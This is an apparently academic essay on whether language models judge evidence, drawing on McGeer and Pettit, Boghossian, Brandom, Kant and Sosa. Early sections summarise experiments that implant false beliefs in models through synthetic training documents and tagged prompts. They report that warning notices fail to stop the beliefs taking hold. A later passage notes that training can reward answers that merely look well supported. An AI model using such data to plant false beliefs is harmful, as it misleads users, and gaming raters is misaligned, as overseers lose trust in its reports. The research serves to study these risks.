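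The researchers then added a notice to the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and had been inserted to make models believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which parts were false. The notices weakened belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. Yet when asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the notice and identified the documents as false.

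Slocum and colleagues suggest that either the model doesn't use its ability to assess documents during training, or it recognises that the documents are false and absorbs them anyway. In either case, no assessment of the evidence controls the resulting belief. This is less surprising given that the training program raises the probability of each false sentence after the warning just as it would without one. People also tend to believe what they read, but a reader who notices such a warning can decide to reconsider what she has taken in.

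One kind of warning did work. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that certain false claims were true. When they later left out the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suspect that the training changed how the model role-plays but not how it ordinarily answers. The instruction was less effective at the top of documents than at the top of conversations. If the researchers are right, the model learned when to assert the claims, which it could do without judging them to be badly supported.

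*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes pairing each labelled falsehood in the training data with a correction. The model can then learn to write the correction, so training can make it more likely to reject the claim, whereas Slocum and colleagues' documents made models more likely to state it. This method might well produce more accurate models, but a model could come to reject a false claim this way as automatically as another model comes to accept it.

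### Whether a rich enough sensitivity would be judgement

These experiments give good reason to think that a system can be sensitive to evidence, and even to the reliability of its sources, without judging. The coin rule follows the evidence accurately without representing any claim about it. The digit network learns more from reliable sources, but nothing suggests that it assesses how reliable they are.

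Someone could object that this argument would also rule out human judgement. No nerve cell in the lost driver's brain considers whether a church tower is good evidence, so if many small events in a brain can add up to a judgement, perhaps many small changes to a network can too. On this view, people value a good judge because she gives more weight to better evidence, discounts unreliable witnesses and notices when two reports have the same origin, so a system that did enough of these things would have everything that matters, whether or not it also had separate thoughts about evidence. Anyone who shares Dennett's view of belief has reason to agree, since people could predict such a system well by assuming that it weighs evidence.

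The objection is right that the simplicity of a training step does not rule out judgement, just as training a model to predict text does not rule out its having beliefs. The models' response to notices that a document was false is a better reason for doubt. A careful reader who learns from such a notice that a document is fabricated can discount its claims, even if she has never seen such a notice before. The models could recognise the notices when asked, but the notices had little effect on what they learned from the documents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model did learn differently from different sources, but only after a long series of examples in which one tag accompanied true claims and the other false ones.

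A defender of the objection can answer that this sensitivity was not rich enough. A training method could conceivably make any sign of unreliability, however unfamiliar, reduce how much a model absorbed. But the network would then need an internal state that tracked how well a text supported its claims and changed with anything relevant to that support. Such a state would be close to what McGeer and Pettit mean by a belief about evidence. A narrower disagreement would remain over whether the system must also attend to the evidence and direct its own assessment of it, or whether having and using that state is enough.

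### Evidence in the prompt

When a model receives evidence in a prompt, the conversation can contain the evidence, an assessment of it and a conclusion. After training, usually only the effect on the weights remains. The model that identified Paris had no list of distances to go back to if some of them later turned out to be wrong. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) points out that researchers can measure what a document in a prompt contributed by deleting it and running the model again. To measure a training document's contribution directly, they would have to retrain the model without it.

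The same information can affect a model differently depending on whether it comes in a prompt or through training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that models sometimes generalise better from information in a prompt than from further training on it. Training worked better when they added inferences that models had drawn from the same information in a prompt. Treutlein and colleagues found the reverse on their tasks. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 relevant examples in the prompt than it did after training, and it essentially failed to identify the cities or the coins. However, they had not let it write out any reasoning about the examples, and they had chosen the tasks to show what training can do.

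Slocum and colleagues' comparison of prompting and training is more relevant to judgement. When they argued for a false claim in the prompt as convincingly as they could, Llama often relied on the claim in related tasks, but it was much more likely to give the claim up when challenged than after being trained on it. It seems that a claim in a prompt can guide a model's answers while leaving the model able to reject it.

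It is therefore possible, but not established, that a model forms judgements when the evidence is in its prompt. Some researchers have described learning from a prompt as Bayesian inference, and others as something like the training rule running inside the network, but both accounts concern simplified models. Models are inconsistent in how they weigh sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals, but that repeating the less credible information could reverse the preference. According to *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt rated its source 0 per cent reliable.

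Training can also determine how a model will treat a prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims. Before each document, they put its claim inside a tag that marked the claim as a fact. They then put new false claims inside the same tag in the prompt. On simple questions, the original model acted on such a claim without mentioning its source 9 per cent of the time. After training on 10,000 claims, it did so 86 per cent of the time.

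They also translated activations from the middle of the network into words. When the original model processed answers based on a false claim, words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up often, but in the trained model they came up no more often than for true claims. Sutradhar and Roger take this as a sign that the trained model no longer registered the claims as false. The trained model still gave way to objections more easily than models trained on one particular claim. The original model had some of what it needed to assess a claim, and training replaced much of that with automatic acceptance of whatever was in the tag. A test for judgement therefore needs to vary the quality of the evidence in the prompt and include signs of good and bad evidence to which the model is unlikely to have learned a fixed response.

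## Attention to evidence as the mark of judgement

In *Sticky judgement and the role of rhetoric*, McGeer and Pettit hold that a judge has to attend to evidence as evidence for or against a claim, and they conclude that creatures without language do not do this. By this standard, adding a routine that rates the quality of each reading would not be enough to turn the table-top robot into a judge.

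### From judging to language

Their argument has five steps, in which *p* stands for any proposition, such as that the bridge is closed.

1. To judge whether *p*, a subject has to ask whether the evidence supports *p*.
2. To ask this, the subject needs beliefs and desires about propositions and evidence, such as the belief that a certain observation supports *p*, or the desire to find out whether *p* is true.
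3. To have these meta-propositional attitudes, the subject must be able to make propositions objects of its attention.
4. Sentences make this possible, because a subject can attend to a sentence that expresses a proposition.
5. So creatures without language do not judge.

McGeer and Pettit say that judging involves asking what the evidence supports, and that asking this involves beliefs about evidence. These are conceptual claims that spell out what McGeer and Pettit mean by judging, so no experiment could refute them, though a critic might prefer another definition.

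The claim about attention is also largely conceptual. The robot is not examining the claim that a cylinder is down, however closely it examines the cylinder. To examine the claim, the robot would have to keep track of it even when it is false and there is no fallen cylinder to examine.

A critic could object that weak evidence may make a creature hesitate even when it isn't thinking about any claim, much as a person can feel unsure without knowing why. Such hesitation is not judgement by McGeer and Pettit's definition, but it could still serve some of the same functions. A critic who calls it judgement may therefore disagree with them only about how to use the word.

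Whether sentences allow a creature to attend to propositions is an empirical question. It is plausible that they do, because people can't point at a proposition but can hear a sentence, repeat it, write it down and ask whether it is true. However, the conclusion depends on the stronger premise that *only* sentences, or something very like them, make this possible. That premise is also empirical and much more doubtful, since a creature might have some other way of keeping a claim in mind while it looks for evidence.

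Another, older worry is whether learning a language could give a creature something new to think about. O'Madagain traces it to Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. It seems that a creature must already be able to think about a thing to learn that an expression refers to it. If so, nobody could become able to think about propositions by learning expressions for them.

McGeer and Pettit could reply that a child can learn to use "the dog is outside" by keeping track of dogs and doors, without thinking about propositions. She can then notice the sentence as another thing in her surroundings, which people accept on some occasions and reject on others. This explains how she could start learning without already having the ability she is supposed to acquire, though it does not fully explain how she comes to think about what the sentence expresses and not just its sound.

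The conclusion does not count against a language model, since it has language. But the argument has other requirements, including a desire to find out whether a claim is true, and a system could have language without meeting them.

Confusingly, engineers also use the name *attention* for a part of many language models. This part calculates how much each earlier fragment of text should affect the processing of the current one, and it does so for every fragment, whether or not the text has anything to do with evidence. So we can't tell whether a model attends to evidence in McGeer and Pettit's sense from the fact that it has "attention" in the engineers' sense.

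### What the ability adds

McGeer and Pettit use *modus ponens*, the inference from "*p*" and "if *p*, then *q*" to "*q*", to show what people gain by attending to propositions. A man might believe that if his neighbour's light is on, she is at home. He sees that the light is on and comes to believe that she is at home. He need not think about his inference, and a much simpler agent could make it too, as long as the first two beliefs reliably produced the third.

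But the man can also ask whether the first two propositions support the third. He may then come to believe that if both are true, the third must be true as well. This belief is about the propositions rather than the light or the neighbour, and he can use it to check the inference he has already made.

Such checks are useful because automatic processes also produce bad inferences. On another evening, he hears his neighbour's voice through the wall and comes to believe that her light is on. His belief is understandable, since her light is usually on when she is at home. But if he considers the inference from "if the light is on, she is at home" and "she is at home" to "the light is on", he can see that she might be sitting in the dark.

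He has noticed that the inference is not *valid*, meaning that its premises could all be true and its conclusion false. Lights and neighbours are neither valid nor invalid, so a creature that could attend only to such things would have no use for the concept of validity. It would have no use for the concept of probability either. It could be more confident of finding food by the river than on the hill, and so have something like credences, without ever thinking that one claim is more probable than the other.

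A creature with the concept of probability can ask whether it is as confident as it should be. A juror who has heard two witnesses tell the same story may feel very sure of it. If she learns that one witness heard the story from the other, she can realise she has counted one piece of evidence twice.

Someone who sees that an inference is valid still has to decide what to believe. A man might believe that his neighbour's light is on and that she is at home whenever it is. If he knocks and finds that she is out, he can't reasonably keep both beliefs. An automatic process might discard whichever belief was weaker, but he can ask which has less support, and may recall that she recently bought a timer for the lamp.

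A language model that used the concept of validity to find a fault in a conclusion it had already reached would be more impressive than one that correctly defined validity, especially if that kind of fault rarely appears in textbooks.

### Deciding whether to believe

In his 2019 lecture, Pettit explained how the ability to judge gives people some control over their beliefs. He starts from speech. If a speaker is to tell others about the world through her careful assertions, she must generally believe what she asserts. Speakers and listeners must also be aware of this, or they would have no reason to trust each other's words. This helps explain why it sounds odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true.

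People can also make assertions silently to themselves, and Pettit counts this as judging too. So someone who judges that *p* can expect to believe *p*. Suppose she decides to judge whether a river is safe to swim in. She knows that whichever way she judges, she will have the matching belief, so if she succeeds in judging, she knowingly ensures that she has a belief on the question. Usually she wanted a belief, so she intends this result and does not merely foresee it.

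A judgement can ensure that a belief is present without causing it. In Pettit's comparison, someone who moves her hand ensures that there is activity in her brain's motor cortex, although that activity comes before the movement. The belief might similarly come before the judgement that ensures it.

In *Making Up Your Mind* (2016), Pettit argued that people can find out what they believe by seeing what they are ready to assent to. The abstracts of his 2019 lectures call this "maker's knowledge". Pettit thinks it lets a speaker vouch for what she says, because she gives up the excuse that she misread her own mind.

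Pettit's argument requires only that people generally believe what they judge, so it allows for exceptions such as the gambler who bets against his own judgement. We can't safely assume that language models meet even this requirement. Tian and Rizoiu's models almost always stated the false claims they had been trained on, but seldom relied on them in the card game. So before we say that a model has formed a belief by reasoning in writing, we should check whether its written conclusion guides what it does next.

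### How conversation could lead to judgement

In *When minds converse* (2025), Pettit uses the link between speech and judgement to explain how judgement might have arisen. O'Madagain's review dates the book to 2024, but the library record gives 2025, and Pettit told Sean Carroll in 2025 that it had just come out.

Pettit imagines *humanoids*, creatures much like human beings who depend on one another to survive but have no language, and asks what would happen if they acquired a simple one. He offers no theory of how they would acquire it, but thinks the ingredients already exist separately in other animals. Vervet monkeys make different alarm calls for snakes and eagles. The calls inform other monkeys, but the monkeys don't seem to call in order to inform them. A chimpanzee that reaches for a stick in its neighbour's cage, however, may be letting the neighbour see what it wants. A simple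 language would combine informative signs like the monkeys' calls with the chimpanzee's intention to communicate.

In one part of the story, a humanoid asks another on higher ground what the animal in the distance is. The second humanoid looks carefully, sees a lion and says so. She has also informed herself, since she might not have looked if nobody had asked. Because she has found that answering questions benefits her, she has a reason to ask herself questions and make an effort to answer them. Pettit calls this effort thinking, and he regards it as a social practice that the humanoids have learned to carry out alone.

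Disagreement also pushes speakers to attend to evidence. In O'Madagain's example, one speaker says that the deer are in the valley and another says they are on the mountain. The two have to hunt together, so they need to settle the matter, and each has a reason to look for evidence for her claim and to state that evidence. Eventually they learn to expect such challenges and to assert something only when they have enough evidence to meet them, and by then they are forming judgements.

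These two pressures lead to slightly different abilities. A humanoid who looks harder at a distant animal intends to find something out, but she may have no beliefs about evidence. When another speaker disagrees with her, she has to work out which observations support her claim over its rival. A program that searches the web when it lacks an answer is more like the humanoid who looks harder. To resemble the speaker who answers a challenge, it would also have to work out how well the results support its answer.

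Pettit's story explains why the humanoids would come to judge, but not what would have to change in their brains. O'Madagain compares this to explaining a trait by natural selection, where a change in the environment helps explain why the trait spread but not how it first appeared. Because Pettit leaves the change in the brain unexplained, he does not need to say that the humanoids think about propositions using sentences, and so he avoids Fodor's worry.

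But this kind of explanation gives weaker support to the claim that creatures without language do not judge, because even if conversation would create pressure to weigh evidence, other things might too. O'Madagain points out that a predator with conflicting signs of where its prey is will catch more if it checks again before choosing. He and his colleagues found some evidence of such checking in apes. Another commentator, Hannes Rakoczy, asks how Pettit's "armchair genealogy" could be made into psychology.

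None of the book's chapters is about AI. However, in *Minds that speak constitute persons and selves*, another of his 2019 lectures, Pettit wanted an account of persons that would explain why there are legal persons and, it seems, why there might be robot ones. So he does not appear to think that only living things could be persons.

Anyone who applies his story to language models has to allow for a very different starting point. The humanoids have beliefs, goals and a need for each other before they have any sentences, while a network is trained on sentences from the start, including countless arguments in which people demand and offer evidence. Later training might create something like the pressure of disagreement if the people who rate a model's answers check whether the evidence supports them. But if the raters reward answers that merely look well supported, training encourages that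 appearance, whereas a humanoid who invents evidence about the deer will go hungry along with everyone she persuades.

### The step that nobody judges

Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* uses an example from geometry, but the neighbour's light can illustrate the same problem. The Tortoise accepts that the light is on, and that if the light is on then the neighbour is at home, but he does not accept that she is at home. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the first two claims are true then she is at home. The Tortoise accepts this too, but still doesn't draw the conclusion.

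Achilles could now add a fourth premise, that if the first three are true then she is at home, but this won't help either. However many premises the Tortoise accepts, he still has to draw the conclusion from them, and accepting another premise is not the same as drawing it.

A similar regress threatens McGeer and Pettit's account. The lost driver sees the river and concludes that she is north of the town. Suppose she could take this step only by first judging that the river supports the conclusion. She would then need another judgement to get from the river and the first judgement to the conclusion. The first judgement also rests on something, such as her memory that the town has only one river, and she would have to judge how good that memory was. If every step from evidence to belief needed a further judgement, she would never complete any of them.

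McGeer and Pettit accept that the last step is a natural process outside the subject's control. The driver can look for evidence and consider how good it is, but the belief may not form even when the evidence is excellent. This is what they mean by calling judgement sticky.

If the last step is automatic in people too, the difference between the driver and the robot must lie in what comes before it. The driver has beliefs about how good her evidence is, and her conclusion depends on them. If she had remembered that a second river ran south of the town, she would not have drawn that conclusion. She can also check any step that worries her, whereas the robot cannot examine any of its steps. She can't check every step, just as an accountant can recheck any sum in a ledger but can't recheck every one of her checks.

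An automatic last step therefore doesn't count against a language model either. Whether the model forms a judgement depends on whether it assesses the evidence before it reaches a conclusion, and whether a different assessment would have led it to a different conclusion.

The philosopher Eric Marcus suggests a different way to stop the regress. *Belief, Inference, and the Self-Conscious Mind*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains his view that when someone infers, she normally knows that she is inferring, and that this knowledge is not an additional act. If seeing that the evidence supports a conclusion is also part of drawing it, then it is not another premise and no regress begins. But this would make judgement harder to detect in a machine. If a model wrote an assessment of the evidence and then a conclusion, that alone would not show that it had drawn the conclusion in the way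 Marcus describes.

### Whether reflection is more of the same

Hilary Kornblith doubts that reflection is as special as many philosophers suppose. They often describe ordinary beliefs as things that merely happen in a person, and reflection as the way she takes charge of them. In *On Reflection* (2012), Kornblith replies that a person who reflects is forming more beliefs, this time about her own beliefs and evidence, and has no more control over the processes that produce them. So if she was passive in forming her ordinary beliefs, she is also passive when she reflects. Reflection may not make her more accurate either, since people are often biased when they assess their own reasons.

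If reflection is no more than one mechanism monitoring another, the improved robot also reflects, because it has a routine that triggers a second scan when two readings disagree. It is then unclear why the driver judges and the robot does not.

McGeer and Pettit can accept much of what Kornblith says. They already allow that judgement ends in a natural process, and they think people judge poorly. They need to show only that reflection lets people do something they could not do otherwise, and more of the same processing can be enough for this. When someone multiplies 47 by 86 on paper, she only multiplies or adds small numbers at each step. But by arranging these steps in the right way, she can solve problems that she could not solve with any one of them.

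Unlike the improved robot, the driver can respond to unfamiliar reasons for doubt. The robot's routine detects one sign of trouble, a disagreement between readings. If someone tells the driver that the river changed course after a flood, she can work out what this means for her evidence, though she has never had to consider such a thing before. She can do this because her beliefs about evidence can combine with anything else she believes.

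Kornblith could answer that this is a difference of degree. A designer could give the robot routines for ten signs of trouble, or ten thousand, and there may be no exact point at which it begins to judge. This seems right, but the distinction is still useful, just as it is useful to distinguish children from adults without a sharp line between them. Kornblith's objection works best against the view that reflection gives people a special kind of authority over their beliefs. It doesn't show that machines can't judge, because if people have only more of the same processing, the fact that a machine has nothing more is no reason to deny that it judges.

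### Whether judging has to be an action

McGeer and Pettit think of judging as something a subject does on purpose. Many other philosophers now appeal to such *mental agency* to explain features of human minds, including why people are responsible for what they believe. Campbell and Greenberg (2023) argue in *Mental agency and rational subjectivity* that these explanations face a dilemma.

Agency alone doesn't explain responsibility for beliefs, because people aren't responsible for everything they do. A host who serves her guests sugar without knowing it contains arsenic poisons them but is not to blame. So anyone who explains responsibility for beliefs by agency has to say what kind of agency they mean.

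If they mean that people choose their beliefs, the claim seems too strong. William Alston observed that nobody could believe, just by choosing to, that the United States is still a British colony, even for half a billion dollars. Carl Ginet thinks that people can sometimes choose, as when someone fifty miles from home wants to enjoy herself and so decides to believe that she locked the front door. Campbell and Greenberg reply that even if Ginet is right, people are also responsible for many beliefs unlike this one, such as those they hold despite clear evidence against them.

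If the defenders of mental agency mean something weaker, the appeal to agency seems redundant. Matthias Steup says that a person who weighs the evidence in court and concludes that the defendant is guilty has decided to believe it. But a critic who denies that people ever decide what to believe can agree that they weigh evidence and reach conclusions. Campbell and Greenberg argue that if weighing evidence and reaching conclusions explains why people are responsible for their beliefs, it does so whether or not anyone calls it agency.

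Conor McHugh replies that responding to reasons can't be separated from agency, because people don't do things for reasons when they are passive. For example, nobody has a headache for a reason, and a paralysed passenger in a self-driving car isn't travelling for a reason, even if she thinks there is a good reason to go where the car is taking her.

Campbell and Greenberg propose a wider category, *rational subjectivity*, which includes states that are neither active nor passive but still belong to a person's rational point of view on the world. If there are such states, McHugh's examples show at most that responding to reasons is never merely passive, not that it is always active.

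Pettit avoids the first half of this dilemma, since he denies that people can choose which answer to believe. The second half is a stronger objection to his view. The driver's agency explains why she pulled over and looked for landmarks instead of driving on with whatever beliefs the view from the car produced. But her response to the evidence, not her agency, explains why she concluded from the landmarks that she was north of the town rather than south, and it would explain this equally well if she had not chosen to look.

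Whether a machine directs its own search for evidence is therefore a separate question from whether its conclusions depend on how it assesses the evidence it has. A language model that receives a question and a file of documents may not choose what it looks at, but this does not prevent it from judging. The driver would also have been judging if a passenger had asked her where they were and handed her a map.

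## Other accounts of what judgement requires

McGeer and Pettit hold that the lost driver makes a judgement and the table-top robot does not, because only the driver attends to evidence as evidence. Other philosophers would probably classify the two the same way, but for different reasons. Some look at how the driver's conclusion arises or what she must be ready to defend, and others at the unity of her mind, what she is trying to do, or whether anything matters to her. A machine might meet one of these criteria but not the others.

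### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) asks what distinguishes an inference from one thought merely following another. Part of his answer is the *taking condition*, which says that someone who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. For example, a man may remember that it rained in the night and know that if it rained, the streets are wet. He infers that the streets are wet only if he takes these premises to support that conclusion and draws it for that reason.

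The condition applies only to judgements that people draw from other things they believe. Boghossian does not think that recognising a friend's face requires taking one thing to support another. But the driver's conclusion that she is north of the town rests on her beliefs about the river, so the condition applies to it.

Boghossian argues for the condition by showing that causation is not enough. He imagines a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second because of its content, but the man is not inferring anything. This isn't because fun is poor evidence of suffering, since people often infer from poor evidence. According to Boghossian, it is because the man doesn't take the first thought to support the second.

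In a later essay, *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Boghossian (2019) adds that we hold people responsible for how well they reason but not for the associations that occur to them. He also notes that a designer could wire any transition into a creature, even one straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove. The creature would arrive at a truth without having to approve of the step.

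It is much harder to say what taking is. The obvious candidate is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, which is close to Pettit's view, but Boghossian doubts that everyone who reasons has such beliefs. In his example, Luke is playing hide-and-seek and sees Drew's bicycle against a tree. He thinks Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, though he may have no concept of one proposition following from another.

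A belief about support would also need support. A detective may believe that fingerprints on a weapon are evidence that the butler used it. McHugh and Way (2016) observe in *Against the Taking Condition* that she would ordinarily infer this from something more general about fingerprints. The taking condition would apply to that inference too, which brings back the regress Lewis Carroll described.

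Taking might be an *intuition*, a state in which something seems true whether or not the person believes it. For example, it can seem that there are more whole numbers than even numbers, even to someone who has learned that there are not. People don't have to justify how things seem to them, so this proposal avoids the detective's problem. But Boghossian does not see how a mere seeming would justify anyone in drawing the conclusion.

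Paul Boghossian prefers the idea that someone who infers is following a rule. A man who reasons that if it rained, the streets are wet, that it did rain, and therefore that the streets are wet is applying the rule modus ponens. He applies the same rule when he reasons about things he barely understands, such as exotic kinds of space-time. This would explain why he did not have to learn each inference separately. But suppose someone follows the rule of answering every email at once. If she does this by consulting the rule, she has to reason that an email has arrived, that the rule tells her to answer it, and therefore that she should. Following a rule then requires inference, which rule-following was supposed to explain.

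Boghossian rejects the simpler view that a person who follows a rule merely has a disposition to move from certain beliefs to others. He argues that the rule explains why she has the disposition, and a disposition cannot explain itself. He concludes by treating rule-following as unanalysable, and suggests that reasoning may be as hard to fit into a scientific view of the world as consciousness is. This is a problem for anyone who wants to test a machine, because it leaves them no list of parts or processes to look for.

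McHugh and Way reject the taking condition. One argument for the condition starts from how odd it would be to infer from a horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no evidence about tests. In *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014), Ulf Hlobil required any account of inference to explain this oddness. The taking condition appears to do so, because it implies that the person both takes the horoscope to support the conclusion and denies that it does.

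McHugh and Way reply that a person who draws a conclusion from premises she thinks don't support it is irrational from her own point of view, whether or not she has contradictory beliefs. Believing something while believing that there is no reason to believe it is just as irrational. Yet believing something can't require a further belief that there is reason to believe it, or a person would need infinitely many beliefs to have any. McHugh and Way accept only that someone who infers is *committed* to her premises supporting her conclusion. She need not have thought about whether they do, but she would be irrational to go on making the inference after deciding that they don't.

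Boghossian's best defence of *taking* appeals to responsibility. Mark Richard had argued that a person can be responsible for reasoning she does not carry out, as a vice-president for quality control is responsible for what happens on the assembly line. Boghossian answers that this shows only that people are responsible for keeping or dropping a belief once they notice it, however it arose. A man who does not know that he is colour-blind makes faulty judgements about colours, but nobody thinks him irrational for it. This is a good reply to Richard, but it does not show that *taking* is the only thing that could make reasoning a person's own. Boghossian says only that no other way is obviously available.

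Other accounts still speak of taking premises to support a conclusion, but they require less for it. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that a system takes its premises to support its conclusion, at least implicitly, if rules built into its architecture guide it from one language-like representation to another. They reserve explicit taking for a richer kind of inference. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies denies that inference requires such taking, arguing that this requirement cannot plausibly account for all the knowledge that people ordinarily think they gain by inference.

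Under Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard, a language model would infer if its network contained representations and rules of the right kind, which researchers would have to establish by examining the network. Boghossian's standard would also require the model to reach its conclusion because it took the evidence to support it. Mistakes would not rule out inference under either standard. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses *bad taking*, in which someone believes a conclusion because the evidence seems to support it, when in fact it does not. On Boghossian's view this is still inference, though bad inference, so a model that commits a fallacy may also have inferred.

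Inferring is not always judging, however. Wright (2012) points out that a person can infer from a supposition, or from a claim she thinks false, to see what would follow. A model that correctly works out what follows from a set of premises may therefore not have judged, since judging also requires accepting the conclusion.

### Undertaking a commitment

Wilfrid Sellars held that when we credit someone with knowledge, we do more than describe what goes on in her. We also treat her claim as one she can justify with reasons. Robert Brandom develops this idea with the example of a parrot trained to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any person, but it doesn't judge that anything is red. A thermometer reliably registers the temperature, and iron reliably rusts in damp surroundings and not in dry ones, but neither makes a claim that it could justify.

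For Brandom, someone who judges or asserts that a thing is red undertakes a *commitment* to whatever follows from that claim, for example that the thing is coloured and not green all over. She also needs *entitlement*, the right to make the claim, and others may ask her to show that she has it. People in a conversation keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, much as players keep score in a game.

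Most of the inferences that matter here depend on what words mean rather than on formal logic, as when someone goes from "the church is west of the river" to "the river is east of the church". Philosophers call these *material inferences*, and *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) explains that Brandom treats formal logic as derived from them. The parrot makes no such inferences. If trained to, it would squawk "red" and "green" one after the other, and it would have no claim to withdraw.

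By contrast, if the lost driver tells her passenger that they are north of the town, she is committed to the claim that driving south will bring them closer to it. If he points out that they have been driving south for an hour and the town is now further away, she has to explain this, find better evidence or withdraw what she said.

Brandom holds that many claims carry entitlement by default. A speaker has to defend such a claim only when somebody has a reason to doubt it, and a challenge can be unreasonable. This is his answer to the worry that his view leads to a regress, since every reason a speaker gives is another claim that someone could challenge.

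A more serious difficulty in applying Brandom's account to machines is that commitments seem to depend on how people treat one another. If so, a community might turn parrots' squawks into judgements just by holding the parrots to them. Brandom can reply that treating someone as committed does not make her so, because people can be mistaken about what others are committed to. He can add that anyone who makes judgements must keep track of commitments herself, by recognising what her own claims and other people's rule out. A parrot cannot do this, however people treat it. But this reply leaves it unclear how much a system must recognise before it can make judgements.

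A capable language model does far better than the parrot here. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that models such as GPT-4 succeed at general inference, meaning that they regularly make reasonably good inferences about many of the subjects people reason about, and do not rely on memory alone. This standard is deliberately low, but a model that meets it can still say what follows from a claim and what conflicts with it, which is half of what Brandom asks.

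Judgement also requires being bound by what one has said. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad asks whether a model that explains itself gives reasons or only produces text in the shape of reasons. He applies Brandom's standard to a short answer from Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. On this standard, a speaker who meets a claim incompatible with her own can lose her entitlement to her claim, and she is then bound by how she repairs or withdraws it.

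A tester should challenge a model's claim and then check whether the model also revises everything that depended on it. Suppose a model advises a traveller to take the 9.15 train because it is direct, and then learns that the train no longer runs on Sundays. It should withdraw the advice, along with the arrival time and the restaurant booking it based on that advice. An apology followed by the same itinerary would suggest that the model had not committed itself to the claim. Such commitments would normally last only as long as the conversation. Whether a machine can also be to blame for a claim that misleads someone is a separate question.

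### Uniting what one represents in a single mind

In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Immanuel Kant contrasts two things a person might say after picking up a stone. If she says that she feels a weight when she carries it, she is reporting that two experiences go together in her. If she says that the stone is heavy, she is making a judgement, because she is claiming that the weight belongs to the stone, whoever carries it.

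For Kant, judging combines representations according to rules, such as the rule that events have causes, so that together they present a single world. It also requires a single subject. He calls her awareness of herself as that subject *apperception*. He holds that she must be able to add "I think" to any of her representations, though she does not have to do so every time.

William James later illustrated why the subject has to be single. If twelve people each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody is thinking the whole sentence, however hard each concentrates. In the same way, if one mind saw the stone and another felt a weight, neither could judge that the stone was heavy.

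Someone might object that information can be unified without self-consciousness. A map combines facts about hundreds of streets and has no thoughts about itself. A Kantian can reply that the map is unified only for a reader, who uses it as a picture of one town. This reply seems right about maps but less obviously right about a robot that uses an internal map to steer, since the robot combines the facts to control its own movements and nobody else has to read them.

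Richard Evans and his colleagues turned Kant's idea into a computer program, the Apperception Engine, described in *Making Sense of Sensory Input* (2021). The program receives a short series of sensor readings and looks for a theory that explains them. A theory consists of some starting facts, rules for how things change, and constraints on what can be true together. The researchers require every theory to meet conditions of unity drawn from Kant. Its objects must all be connected by some relation, its concepts must exclude one another in definite ways, and every moment must fit the rules. The program chooses the simplest theory that meets these conditions.

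One of their examples has two sensors, each of which is on or off. Suppose the readings go like this:

- Sensor A: on, off, on, on, off
- Sensor B: on, on, off, on, on

No rule about "on" and "off" alone can explain the sensor readings, since "on" is sometimes followed by "on" and sometimes by "off". The program therefore invents three hidden states that follow one another in a cycle. A sensor is on in states 1 and 2 and off in state 3. If sensor A starts in state 2 and sensor B in state 1, the theory yields exactly these readings and predicts that A will be on next and B will be off. The program also invents a relation between the two sensors, because without one they would not belong to a single world.

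Evans and colleagues tested the engine on simple grid-like systems that change by fixed rules, on rhythms and tunes, on objects that pass behind one another, on tasks that combine several senses, and on letter sequences like those in intelligence tests. The engine had to predict later readings, work out earlier ones and fill in gaps. They reported that it did much better than the neural networks they compared it with and reached human-level performance on the letter sequences. In later work they joined it to a neural network so that it could start from raw images.

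This is impressive evidence that Kant's requirements of unity can help a system make sense of very little data, but it leaves open whether the engine satisfies his account of judgement. A defender could say the engine does, because Kant's "I" adds no information to a thought and only marks the fact that one system holds everything together, which is true of the engine.

But the engine has no representation of itself, and it cannot regard its theory of the sensors as a view of its own that might be wrong. In its basic form it takes every reading as given and looks for a theory to fit, so, like the table-top robot, it never checks whether a reading is good evidence. It is fairer to say that the engine carries out the part of Kant's account that concerns combining representations under rules, and only models the part that concerns a self-conscious subject.

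To meet the whole requirement, a machine would have to distinguish how things appear to it from how they are, and assign the appearance to itself. If a system learns that someone has put a red filter over its camera lens, it should conclude that a door looks red to it but may be white, and revise all its other conclusions about colours from that camera. A language model with access to images might well do this. Its correct use of the word "I" would be weak evidence that it assigns the appearance to itself, since it has learned from people who use the word correctly.

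### Trying to get it right, and not by luck

Ernest Sosa compares a belief with an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, and *apt* if it is accurate because it is skilful. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate but not apt.

In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), Sosa uses this comparison to define judgement. To judge is to affirm something, aloud or silently, in an attempt to affirm it aptly, which means being right through one's own competence. He distinguishes this from *functional belief*, a state that guides behaviour without any such attempt. The table-top robot's beliefs are functional, as are most of a driver's beliefs on a familiar road.

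His main argument is based on guessing. A quiz show contestant who has no idea of the answer picks one anyway, because there is no penalty for a wrong answer. She wants to be right, and she affirms something, but she isn't judging. So judgement must require more than an attempt at truth.

Sosa also describes a man having an eye test. As the letters get smaller, the man stops being confident that he can read them, but he keeps answering because the technician wants an answer. He is still right every time, though he doesn't know it. His eyesight is reliable at this size, and he may even know the letters in some undemanding sense, but Sosa holds that he is no longer judging because he regards his answers as guesses.

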